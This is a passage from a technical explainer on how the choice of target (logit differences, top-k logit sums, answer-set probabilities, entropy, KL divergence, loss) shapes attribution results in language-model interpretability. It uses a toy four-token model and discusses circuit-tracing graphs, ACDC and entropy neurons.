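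This subtraction cancels what the two prompts share and gives a difference for every token, whereas a logit difference cancels what two tokens share within one prompt. The analyst must now choose a second prompt instead of a second token, and a different prompt would bring out different words. Activation patching with a logit difference requires choosing both a corrupted prompt, which determines what information the patch restores, and a foil token, which determines which of the patch's effects on the output are counted.

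## Several tokens at once: top-k logits and answer sets

A logit difference compares two candidate answers, but many prompts allow more. The sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" can continue with any number from 12 to 99. An analyst who wants to explain several tokens together can:

- attribute the logits of the k highest-scoring tokens one at a time;
- add up those k logits and attribute the sum;
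- attribute the probability that the next token belongs to a chosen set of answers.

These designs are easy to confuse because they can all start from the same list of tokens. In the four-token model with k = 2, that list is Paris and Lyon, and gradient times input gives the following scores.

| Target | "France" | "capital" | "uniform" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris logit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lyon logit | 2 | 0 | 1 |
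| Sum of the two logits | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum after subtracting the mean logit from each | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability of the set {Paris, Lyon} | 0.238 | 0 | 0 |

Separate attributions show what raises or lowers each candidate's logit, and the analyst can subtract one from another to compare candidates. The raw sum shows what raises the leading logits in total. It is a poor guide to the prediction, since it ranks "uniform" above "capital" even though "uniform" changes no probability. Subtracting the mean logit from each leading logit makes the sum compare the leading tokens with the average token in the vocabulary.

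The log-probability of a set $S$ explains why the model chose one of these answers rather than anything else. If $P_S$ is the total probability of the set, the gradient is

$$\nabla \ln P_S = \sum_{k \in S} \frac{p_k}{P_S} \nabla z_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j.$$

A feature gets credit if it raises the average logit inside the set more than the average logit of the whole vocabulary, with tokens weighted by probability in both averages. "France" adds the same amount to both members of the set, so its score is still 0.238, as it was for Paris alone. "Capital" adds 0.731 on average both inside the set and overall, so it scores zero.

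Changing the answer set changes the scores. For {Paris, Rome}, they are 0 for "France", 0.269 for "capital" and 0 for "uniform". These scores explain why the model named a capital, whereas those for the previous set explain why it named a French city.

The order of the sum and the logarithm also matters. Adding the log-probabilities of Paris and Lyon, instead of taking the logarithm of their total probability, gives "capital" a score of −0.462, because "capital" raises the log-probability of Paris at a rate of 0.269 but lowers that of Lyon at a rate of 0.731. A sum of log-probabilities is high only if every token in the list is likely, which is an odd requirement for alternative answers.

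### Separate output nodes in attribution graphs

The best-known use of separate attributions is the attribution graph, a diagram of how a model computes its next token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's feed-forward layers. Its units are mostly inactive and easier to interpret than ordinary neurons. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for the prompt, which makes the direct effects between units linear.

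Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the software. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe this library, which builds a graph as follows:

1. It runs the model on the prompt and finds the active transcoder units.
2. It selects the ten most likely next tokens, or the smallest number of top tokens that together have 95% of the probability, whichever is fewer. Each becomes a separate output node.
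3. It runs a backward pass from each output node, which gives the direct contribution of every earlier node to that token's logit. It repeats this for the transcoder units, to find what activated them.
4. It prunes the graph to a readable size.

In the four-token model, Paris and Lyon together have 88.1% of the probability, so the library would add Rome to pass 95% and leave out "the".

Separate nodes are useful when part of a circuit affects the candidates differently. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The words "plays" and "sport" activate units that raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The name activates units related to basketball that raise the basketball logit and lower the football logit. If the basketball and football logits were summed,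 the contributions from "sport" would add together while those from "Michael Jordan" would partly cancel, even though the name determines which of the two sports the model favors.

Pruning still requires a single ranking of the nodes. Ameisen and colleagues obtain one by combining the attributions after computing them. Let $A$ be the table of edge weights, with a row for each receiving node. The algorithm replaces every weight by its absolute value and rescales each row to sum to 1. The influence of all the nodes on the output is then

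$$w^\top (A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots),$$

where $w$ contains the probability of each output node and zeros for all other nodes. The powers of $A$ account for paths with one, two, three or more steps. The algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand.

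If the three features of the four-token model are the nodes and Paris, Lyon and Rome are the outputs, the rule divides the influence as follows.

| Output nodes | "France" | "capital" | "uniform" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logits | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| Logits minus the mean logit | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Weighting by probability does not remove the credit for "uniform", because the weights apply to whole output nodes and "uniform" contributes to all of them. The code that builds the graph therefore needs to subtract the mean logit. Once it does, "capital" gets a third of the influence. Its effects on Paris and Lyon cancelled in the centred sum, but here both count because the graph uses absolute values to calculate influence. The finished graph can still show edge signs, so a reader can see that "capital" favours Paris and works against Lyon.

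Ameisen and colleagues checked the influence score on 20 prompts by removing each transcoder unit and measuring the KL divergence between the output distributions before and after. Influence predicted the divergence better than either the unit's activation or its direct edge to the output. This result supports counting indirect paths, but they did not vary the number of output nodes or their weights.

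The 95% rule can also leave out competing tokens. If one token has 96% of the probability, it is the graph's only output node. If a unit raised that token's probability by suppressing the runner-up, no edge would show this. Hanna and colleagues let users add the runner-up by changing the number of output nodes, or supply another function of the logits, such as a logit difference.

Version 0.5.0 of the library, on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, keeps the limits of ten tokens and 95%. It includes a demonstration of custom targets, which can be particular logits or directions in the model's internal space. A weighted sum of logits corresponds to such a direction. With $W_k$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $k$, the direction for the log-probability of an answer set at a given prompt is

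$$\sum_{k \in S} \frac{p_k}{P_S} W_k - \sum_j p_j W_j.$$

An analyst can therefore trace an answer set with one custom direction. The gradient shrinks as the set's total probability approaches 1, as it does for any log-probability.

Attribution graphs are easy to share, but a shared graph may not include the settings used to generate it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models. Neuronpedia's published file format has an optional field for the maximum number of output nodes.

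### Adding the logits before attribution

Some researchers add several logits together and attribute the sum. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their target was the unweighted sum of the five highest logits. They say this follows Ameisen and colleagues, but that group's pruning algorithm keeps a separate node for each output token and weights each node by its token's probability.

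The sum is convenient because one backward pass scores every neuron. Arora and colleagues computed gradients with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers, and multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient. They kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of the total, which left 257 for the Dallas question. They then read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons, selected 23, and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

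To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fitted the groups' names. For example, suppressing "Texas" made the model name capitals of other states. Suppressing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

These tests are good evidence that the summed target finds neurons that matter, but they cannot show which neurons it misses, because the analyst only tests neurons that passed the threshold. For example, a neuron that raises the Austin logit and lowers the Houston logit by the same amount would score zero if both cities were in the top five.

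The threshold depends on the arbitrary baseline of the logits. Suppose the top five logits add up to 100, so that a neuron needs a score of 0.5 to be in the circuit. Adding 10 to every logit would raise the total to 150 and the required score to 0.75. Some neurons would drop out of the circuit although the model's behaviour had not changed.

The same paper uses logit differences to test its circuits on subject–verb agreement, where the wrong verb form serves as the foil. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right form. This supports using neurons as units of analysis, but it is not evidence for the top-five sum, which the test did not use.

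*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by separating the outputs again at a later stage. It first selects neurons using the same sum of five logits. For each selected neuron, it then computes the neuron's contribution to each of the five logits and a score for how much each prompt token activates the neuron. An automatic procedure groups neurons with similar contributions and scores, and a language model describes the groups.

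The grouping needed separate contributions. Neurons that respond to similar parts of the prompt often have opposite effects on the output, and putting them in the same group would make it harder to control the model by adjusting the whole group. When k-means, a standard clustering method, was used to form 64 groups, 10.3% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every logit. ADAG's procedure, which requires both the inputs and the outputs to be similar, reduced this to 0.0%.

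The later stage can't recover neurons removed when filtering by the sum. In the four-token model, "capital" has a centred contribution of 0.5 to Paris and −0.5 to Lyon. Its profile would show that it separates the two, but a filter based on the centred sum would remove it before anyone computed the profile.

Using a sum also saves little computation in a full attribution graph. Each node that the graph explains requires a backward pass, and the PyPI version allows up to 7,500 transcoder units by default, so having ten output nodes instead of one adds very little. The saving matters more when the analyst wants only one score per neuron.

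### Answer sets and the "greater-than" task

Some tasks determine which tokens belong together. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien used one in 2023 to study how GPT-2 small compares numbers. A prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" should lead to an ending above 11, so the 88 endings from 12 to 99 are valid and the 12 from 00 to 11 are invalid.

No single token represents the right answer here. A comparison of 12 with 11 would test only the boundary, and a comparison of 40 with 05 would depend on how common those particular years are in text. A target that fits the task is the total probability of the valid endings minus the total probability of the invalid ones:

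$$D = \sum_{y > 11} p_y - \sum_{y \leq 11} p_y.$$

$D$ is 1 if the model always gives a valid ending and −1 if it always gives an invalid one. If all the probability is on these 100 endings, $D$ equals twice the probability of a valid ending minus 1, so both quantities give the same ranking of components.

If other tokens have some of the probability, components that merely help the model produce a number also get credit under $D$. Suppose valid endings have 60% of the probability, invalid endings 10% and all other tokens 30%. A component that slightly raises the logits of all 100 endings increases $D$ at a rate of (0.6 − 0.1) × 0.3 = 0.15. A component that raises only the valid endings' logits increases it at a rate of 0.30. The first component gets half as much credit as the second, although it does nothing to compare the years.

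The logarithm of the ratio between the two sets avoids this:

$$\ln \frac{\sum_{y > 11} p_y}{\sum_{y \leq 11} p_y} = \ln \sum_{y > 11} e^{z_y} - \ln \sum_{y \leq 11} e^{z_y}.$$

This ratio extends the logit difference from two tokens to two sets. A component that raises all the endings equally has a rate of 0, and one that raises only the valid endings has a rate of 1. Like a logit difference, the ratio doesn't change if most of the probability moves to tokens outside both sets. It can also be very sensitive to invalid endings that the model almost never produces, whereas $D$ barely responds to them.

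Either target treats all the valid endings as interchangeable, which hides some of what a model does. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* studied the same task using cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs. According to Lindsey and colleagues' summary, one unit Goodfire found is active only when the first year ends in a number close to 11. It suppresses endings below 11 and promotes larger ones, so it would receive positive attribution under both $D$ and the ratio.

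Another unit promotes even endings when the first year is odd. Half of the 88 valid endings are even, as are half of the 12 invalid ones. If the model spread its probability evenly within each set, this unit would have no first-order effect on $D$. A score of zero is right if the question is how GPT-2 chooses a later year. But the unit is part of how the model chooses a particular year, and separate attributions for each ending reveal it.

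Some other units promote large numbers whatever the first year is, so they would get credit on the 1711 prompt without comparing anything. To distinguish them from units that do compare years, an analyst needs prompts with different first years, each with its own valid set. Lindsey and colleagues likewise suggest that a family of graphs over many inputs could give a more general picture of the circuit than a graph of a single prompt.

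### Choosing the tokens and keeping them fixed

When no task defines the set of tokens, the analyst must choose k. In the four-token model, each value of k gives different scores for "France", "capital" and "uniform".

| k | Sum of raw logits | Sum of centred logits | Log-probability of the top k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.238, 0.269, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 0, 0) | (0.238, 0, 0) |
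| 3 | (4, 2, 3) | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.058, 0.024, 0) |
| 4 | (4, 2, 4) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

In the raw sum, the share of the total attributed to "uniform" grows with each additional token, from a quarter at k = 1 to two fifths at k = 4. In the centred sum, adding Lyon to Paris removes the credit for "capital", and adding Rome restores it. Under the log-probability, "capital" ranks first at k = 1 but is tied for last with "uniform" at k = 2.

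A real vocabulary is much larger, so these swings may be smaller or average out. An analyst can check by tracing the same prompts with k = 1, 5 and 10 and comparing the highest-scoring components. If the analyst computes each logit's attributions separately, adding up the first five or ten requires no further backward passes.

There is no natural choice of k when the distribution is flat. If GPT-2 gave each of the 88 valid endings nearly the same probability, ten output nodes would cover only about 11% of their total probability, and tiny differences between the logits would decide which endings became nodes. The 95% rule doesn't help, since the limit of ten applies first. An answer set works well here because the task determines which tokens it includes.

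Spelling variants cause a different problem. Tokenisers often have separate tokens for a word with and without a capital letter, or with and without a leading space. Suppose the four-token model had two tokens for Paris, "Paris" and "paris", each with half of the original probability, or 32.2%. Both would rank above Lyon, which has 23.7%, so they would be the top two tokens. The raw sum would become (4, 2, 2), and the score for "capital" would double because of how the vocabulary divides words.

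A set that includes both spellings along with Lyon keeps its scores of (0.238, 0, 0), because adding the spellings' probabilities restores the original total. Under the pruning rule for attribution graphs, the two Paris nodes would each have half of the original weight, so every feature's influence would also stay the same, provided that the variants did not push other tokens past the limit of ten. Near-synonyms are harder, because someone has to decide whether a token such as "the" counts as the beginning of a right answer.

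The list of tokens can also change during an experiment. Removing "France" changes the logits to (2, 1, 2, 1), and Rome replaces Lyon in the top two. The measured effect then depends on whether the code keeps the original two tokens or selects the top two again.

| Target | Drop with Paris and Lyon fixed | Drop with the top two selected again |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw logits | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of centred logits | 2 | 1 |
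| Log-probability of the set | 0.566 | 0.186 |

Selecting the top tokens again after an intervention hides part of the effect because the new answers replace the old ones in the sum. In the Dallas experiment, for example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons led the model to name the capitals of other states. If those capitals received logits as high as those of the original top five, the sum over the new top five would not change. Arora and colleagues avoided the problem by looking at the model's predictions after each intervention.

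Changes in the top-k list don't affect a gradient at the original prompt unless two tokens are exactly tied, because an infinitely small change to the input doesn't alter the list. They can affect Integrated Gradients, because the top tokens at the baseline may be unrelated to those at the full prompt. For any method that moves away from the original prompt, the analyst should record the token list from the unmodified run and use it throughout.

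## The whole distribution: entropy, divergence and loss

Even a long list of top tokens leaves out most of the vocabulary. Entropy and KL divergence reduce the whole predicted distribution to one number. The loss, which developers minimise in training, belongs with them because all three are averages of $-\ln p_k$, the surprise of token $k$. Surprise is small for a likely token and large for an unlikely one. The three targets differ in how much weight they give each token.

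| Target | Formula | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | its current probability $p_k$ |
| KL divergence from a reference $q$ | $-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k - H(q)$ | its fixed probability $q_k$, usually from the unmodified run |
| Loss | $-\ln p_y$ | 1 for the token $y$ that comes next in the text, 0 for the rest |

The term $H(q)$ is the entropy of the reference, a constant that makes the divergence zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal. All three targets are shift-invariant because they depend only on probabilities.

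### Entropy

Raising the logit of token $i$ raises its own probability at the rate $p_i(1 - p_i)$ and lowers the probability of every other token $j$ at the rate $p_i p_j$. The derivative of the entropy is therefore

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -\sum_j \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i}(\ln p_j + 1) = -p_i(\ln p_i + H).$$

The 1 in the bracket drops out because changes in probability always sum to zero. The remaining term compares the token's surprise with the average surprise, which is the entropy. Raising a token's logit lowers the entropy if the token is less surprising than average, and increases it if the token is more surprising.

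In the four-token model the entropy is 0.948. Paris has a surprise of 0.440, which is below the entropy, and the other three tokens have surprises above it. The derivative of the entropy is therefore negative for the Paris logit (−0.327) and positive for Lyon (0.117), Rome (0.130) and "the" (0.080). "France" adds 2 to the Paris and Lyon logits, so its score is 2 × (−0.327 + 0.117) = −0.420. "Capital" gets −0.327 + 0.130 = −0.197, and "uniform" gets 0.

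"France" therefore contributes most to the model's certainty, although the gradient of the log-probability of Paris ranks "capital" first. Increasing "France" slightly would mainly move probability from Rome and "the" to both French cities. This would concentrate the distribution without raising the probability of Paris relative to its closest rival.

These scores equal the negated diagonal of the Fisher information matrix only because the model is so simple. Its logits are the sum of what the features add, and "France" and "capital" do not overlap. In general, a feature's entropy gradient is minus the covariance, under the predicted distribution, between what the feature adds to each logit and the logit itself. In a real network, a feature can favour unlikely tokens, which makes its entropy gradient positive, but a negated Fisher score is never positive.

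Entropy does not depend on which token is most likely. Suppose a fourth feature lowers the Paris logit by 1 and raises the Lyon logit by 1. The logits become (3, 4, 2, 1) and the model answers "Lyon", but the entropy is still 0.948 because the four probabilities are the same numbers in a different order. The feature's removal score for entropy is therefore zero, even though removing it changes the answer. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.407, more than for removing "France".

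When a model has only two possible outputs, explaining the entropy adds little to explaining the probability $p$ of one of them. The gradient of the entropy is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$ times the gradient of $p$, so every feature's score is multiplied by the same number and the ranking by size stays the same.

Entropy attributions are easy to compute. Captum, an open-source explanation library, lets users replace its default target with their own function of the logits, and Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the entropy of the output as an example in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*. Papers on attribution also use entropy to describe the inputs rather than as a target. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) calculate how uncertain a model would be about each token of the prompt, given the tokens around it.

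### Crediting inputs for uncertainty

The fullest treatment of entropy as a target comes from work on ordinary classifiers and regression models. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) starts with an outcome drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is one feature, $X$, and whose standard deviation is another, $Z$. Explaining the predicted mean gives all the credit to $X$ and none to $Z$, even though $Z$ alone determines how far the outcome is likely to fall from the prediction.

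Their solution is to keep the Shapley value and change the payoff that it divides. They compare several payoffs:

- minus the KL divergence between the full prediction and the prediction from a subset of the features;
- minus the cross-entropy between the same two predictions, which is the first part of the KL formula without the constant;
- the log-probability of the true outcome, which requires labelled data;
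- the entropy of the prediction from a subset, or minus that entropy.

The first two always give identical Shapley values because they differ only by a constant, which cancels when we subtract one payoff from another. In the four-token model, with zeros for absent features, the values are 0.328 for "France", 0.111 for "capital" and 0 for "uniform", which add up to the divergence between the full prediction and the uniform one. Negative entropy gives the same values in this model because "France" and "capital" act independently. If we added the feature that swaps Paris and Lyon, the values would differ.

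When the payoff is entropy, attributions depend heavily on how absent features are treated. Suppose the prompt could name France or Italy with equal probability, and the model is certain of the capital either way. If we average the two predictions and then take the entropy, we get 0.693 nats, because the averaged prediction is split evenly between Paris and Rome. Naming the country reduces the entropy to zero, so the country gets the credit. If we instead take the entropy of each prediction and then average, the result is zero whether or not we know the country, so the country gets no credit. Watson and colleagues define both versions, prove that they differ by a KL divergence, and use the second in their experiments.

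Their clearest test had ten features, five of which determined the average of an outcome while the other five determined its variance. They trained one model to predict the average and another to predict the variance. In each case the Shapley values of the irrelevant features clustered around zero, so the features that explained the prediction were entirely different from those that explained the uncertainty. In another test, on four standard two-class datasets, they added a little noise to one randomly chosen feature. That feature's entropy scores became large, which shows that the method can trace unusual uncertainty to its source.

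The evidence for text is weaker. Watson and colleagues show two film reviews, both chosen because a sentiment classifier with only two labels gave them high-entropy predictions. The highlighted words include odd pairings such as "laughing and crying".

Entropy also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. A model may be unsure because it lacks knowledge or because many continuations are possible. Watson and colleagues separate the two by using several versions of a model. They subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the difference reflects disagreement among the versions. A single run of a language model gives only the total uncertainty. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same approach, which it calls InfoSHAP, to predictions with several parts.

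### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some parts of a language model seem to exist mainly to change the entropy of its output distribution. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last layer that earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. These neurons have unusually large output weights but add almost nothing to any token's logit.

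Stolfo and colleagues trace the effect of entropy neurons to the normalisation step just before the logits. GPT-2 subtracts the mean from its final hidden vector and divides the vector by its standard deviation. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of this vector's 768 directions have almost no effect on the logits, because the unembedding matrix maps them close to zero. An entropy neuron adds a large vector along these directions. This increases the standard deviation, so the normalisation shrinks the rest of the hidden vector and all the logits move closer together.

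If a neuron of this kind shrank the four-token model's logits by a fifth, to (3.2, 2.4, 1.6, 0.8), the entropy would rise from 0.948 to 1.072 and the probability of Paris would fall from 64% to 57%. The order of the tokens would stay the same.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average value on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in loss, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the change in loss was much smaller with the scale fixed, in some cases a small fraction of the full effect. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in models of up to seven billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Gemma.

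Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, multiplies a neuron's output by the unembedding matrix and assumes a fixed normalisation scale, so it misses most of what an entropy neuron does. Switching the target to entropy would not help as long as the scale stays fixed, because a neuron that changes no logits cannot change the entropy. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues also hold normalisation factors fixed, so they have the same limitation.

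If the scale can change, the neuron does affect the logit difference, but the result is misleading. In the example, Paris's lead over Lyon falls from 1 to 0.8, so the neuron seems to suppress Paris. If Lyon had the higher logit, the same neuron would seem to promote Paris. Entropy describes the neuron's role correctly in both cases.

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, one of the model's strongest entropy neurons, appears to act as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. These effects partly cancel when averaged over many prompts. Stolfo and colleagues also gave the model 100-token passages twice in a row. The model becomes very confident during the repeat, and holding the neuron at its average activation from the first copy reduced the entropy further, by up to 70%. The neuron's activation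 depended on the attention heads that detect repetition.

Stolfo and colleagues describe a second group, token frequency neurons, which push the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies in the training text. They measured this with the KL divergence between those frequencies and the model's output. Because the effect is spread over the whole vocabulary, a single logit would show only a small part of it.

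### The missing gradient of KL divergence

More often, the reference in a KL divergence is the model's own output before an intervention. The divergence then measures how much the intervention changed the prediction, whichever tokens gained or lost probability, so an analyst doesn't need a correct answer, a foil or a list of tokens.

But this target has no useful gradient at the original prompt. The derivative with respect to a logit is

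$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel p) = p_i - q_i,$$

and before any intervention $p$ and $q$ are the same. Every derivative is zero, so every feature and component gets a score of zero. This happens in any smooth model, because the divergence is never negative and reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions match. A function is flat at its minimum. Code that computes this gradient will return zeros or, worse, rounding errors that look like a ranking.

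There are several ways to avoid the problem. The table gives each feature's score in the four-token model as the amount by which it reduces the divergence from the full prediction.

| Method | "France" | "capital" | "uniform" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the full prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing the feature | 0.328 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Curvature at the full prompt (Fisher matrix) | 0.210 | 0.098 | 0 |
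| Gradient at the baseline of zeros | 0.762 | 0.231 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from the same baseline | 0.328 | 0.111 | 0 |

The first-order term in the expansion of the divergence vanishes at the minimum. Removal avoids this problem because it takes a large step away from the minimum. The curvature describes how quickly the divergence grows near the minimum. Liu and colleagues derive the Fisher matrix from the second-order term, which is the first that remains.

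A gradient taken at a different input works because $p$ and $q$ differ there. At the baseline of zeros, the gradient overstates the effect of "France" by a factor of 2.3 because the divergence falls fastest at the start of the path. Integrated Gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient along the path. Its scores match the removal scores exactly here, but only because the two features act independently.

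The path that Integrated Gradients follows is a weakness in a real language model, because the points along it are not text. Liu and colleagues plotted the gradients that the method averages for a logit target in Llama 3.2. When they scaled the input vectors to about 1% of their size, the gradients were large and fell mostly on the earliest tokens, whatever those tokens were. Halfway along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. A KL target would probably make the problem worse, since its gradient fades to zero as the path approaches the real prompt, so the unnatural inputs determine the average. Starting from a corrupted but meaningful prompt, as in activation patching, avoids a baseline of empty vectors, but the points between the two prompts are still not text.

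The order of the two distributions also matters. With the original prediction first, as in the table, the divergence is large when an intervention makes a likely token very unlikely. With the modified prediction first, it is large when an intervention makes an unlikely token likely. Reversing the order in the four-token model changes the removal scores to 0.434 for "France" and 0.120 for "capital". The gradient at the original prompt is zero with either order.

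### KL divergence in circuit discovery

The best-known use of KL divergence as a target is ACDC, an automatic circuit-search algorithm. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a network of connections between its components, with about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the value passed along one connection at a time with the value from a corrupted prompt. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit.

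Conmy and colleagues chose KL divergence partly because it applies to any next-token task, while a logit difference requires two chosen tokens. They also found that an algorithm that maximises the logit difference can push it well beyond the model's own value. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small prefers the right name by 4.11 logits, but some pruned circuits reached more than 15. Such a circuit misdescribes the model because it does the task better than the model does. KL divergence penalises a change from the model's output in either direction.

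An alternative is to keep the circuit's logit difference as close as possible to the model's. Conmy and colleagues found this unstable because the logit difference moved above and below the target value during pruning. The same component could help or hurt, depending on the order in which the algorithm tested the connections.

They compared the targets on three tasks for which researchers, including some of the same people, had already mapped circuits by hand. Each score below is the area under a curve that plots correctly recovered connections against false ones. A perfect method would score 1 and random guessing 0.5. Subnetwork probing is an alternative method that learns which components to keep.

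| Task | Task's usual target | ACDC with KL | ACDC with usual target | Subnetwork probing with KL | Subnetwork probing with usual target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | logit difference | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Python documentation | logit difference | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 |
| Greater-than | probability difference | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 |

KL divergence was far better for ACDC on two tasks. For subnetwork probing, it was better on one task and made almost no difference on the others, so the benefit depends partly on how an algorithm uses its target. Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC worked better with the logit difference on the documentation task, but KL divergence scores slightly higher in their table of areas under the curve. They conclude that KL divergence was the least flawed target they tried, but that results varied too much between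 tasks to support a general recommendation.

HISP, a third method in the comparison, has the zero-gradient problem. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the target, and the published formula takes that gradient on the clean run. Read literally, the formula gives every component a score of zero under KL divergence. Yet Conmy and colleagues report areas between 0.69 and 0.81, so the code either took the gradient somewhere other than the clean run or ranked components by rounding error. These figures are therefore weak evidence for comparing targets.

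Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because it revealed two harmful heads in the indirect-object circuit. When ACDC used the logit difference, it did not find those heads at any threshold. The results are compatible because the procedures treat signs differently. Zhang and Nanda looked for large effects in either direction, whereas ACDC deletes components whose removal does little harm to the target, and removing a harmful head improves the logit difference. With KL divergence, removing such a head worsens the match with the full model's output, and ACDC recovered both heads at a very low threshold. At that threshold, however, the circuit also contained many heads that are absent from the circuit mapped by hand.

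A circuit can closely match a known one and still fail at the task. In the documentation task, the full model scores the right parameter name an average of 0.48 logits above wrong names. With KL divergence as the target, ACDC found a 34-connection circuit very similar to the hand-mapped one, but it scored wrong names 1.7 logits above the right one. The hand-mapped circuit did about as badly. With the logit difference as the target, ACDC found a larger circuit of 98 connections, which scored the right name 0.32 logits above wrong names and also had a lower KL divergence. Because the circuits differ in size, this is a poor comparison of the two targets, but the results are a good reason to report both the logit difference and the KL divergence for any circuit.

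### Loss on the true next token

The loss is minus the log-probability that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next in the text. When that token is also the model's top prediction, attributing the loss instead of the top token's log-probability reverses the signs of the scores but keeps their ranking by magnitude. When the top prediction is wrong, the two targets are based on different tokens, so their attributions can differ in more than sign.

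Suppose the prompt "The capital of France is" comes from a document that continues "the city of Paris". The true next token is then "the". The four-token model gives it a probability of 3.2%, so the loss is 3.44. The gradient scores for this loss are 1.762 for "France", 0.731 for "capital" and 0 for "uniform". Both informative words raise the loss because they move probability away from "the". The same two words also had positive scores for the log-probability of "Paris", 0.238 and 0.269, but there a positive score meant that the word supported the answer.

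An attribution of the loss therefore explains why the model failed to expect this text, not why it chose Paris. This is useful for finding the cause of an error, but here the model made no factual error, since "the city of Paris" and "Paris" are both right. Loss penalizes probability on any token other than the one in the document, even if that token is also correct.

Signed loss attributions can cancel when averaged over a dataset. For a single prompt, the loss gradients of all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities, sum to zero. This sum is the gradient of the cross-entropy between the model's output and itself, which is zero for the same reason as the KL gradient. If the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, the signed scores will therefore cancel over many examples of the same prompt. Squaring each gradient before averaging prevents this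 and gives an estimate of the Fisher matrix.

Loss and KL divergence can still lead to similar conclusions when the next token is predictable. Conmy and colleagues used ACDC with KL divergence to find circuits for continuing repeated text in a two-layer model. When they measured the loss of those circuits, the comparison between methods looked much the same.

### Three targets compared on six models

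Liu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these choices in recent language models. Their three methods, the Jacobian Scopes, score a prompt token by the length of its gradient, $\| v^\top J_t \|$, and differ only in the direction $v$ in the final hidden space. Semantic Scope uses the unembedding row of a chosen token, so the target is that token's logit. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement changes the predicted distribution most. Temperature Scope uses the direction of the hidden state, so the target is that state's length. The last two don't require a chosen token.

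Temperature Scope rests on the fact that the logits are the length of the hidden state multiplied by the logits of a vector of length 1 in the same direction. Making the hidden state longer spreads the logits apart, as lowering the sampling temperature does. Liu and colleagues had forecasting in mind. When Llama 3.2 continues a series of two-digit numbers, its prediction is often a bell curve over neighbouring numbers. They prove that the variance of such a curve is

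$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{2 \beta b},$$

where $\beta$ is the length of the hidden state and $b$ describes how sharply the logits of the unit-length vector fall away from their peak.

In one example, the prediction was spread over about 20 numbers, and the true value was 84. Semantic Scope explained only the logit of "84". Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches of the series that resembled the most recent one. Liu and colleagues consider this result more informative.

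However, the length of the hidden state differs from the entropy. The formula links the length to the variance only if $b$ stays the same, and a prompt token can change $b$ by changing the direction of the hidden state. The four-token model shows how much the length and the entropy can differ if we treat its three features as the hidden state.

| Score | "France" | "capital" | "uniform" |
|---|---|---|---|
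| Semantic Scope for Paris | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher Scope | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature Scope | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
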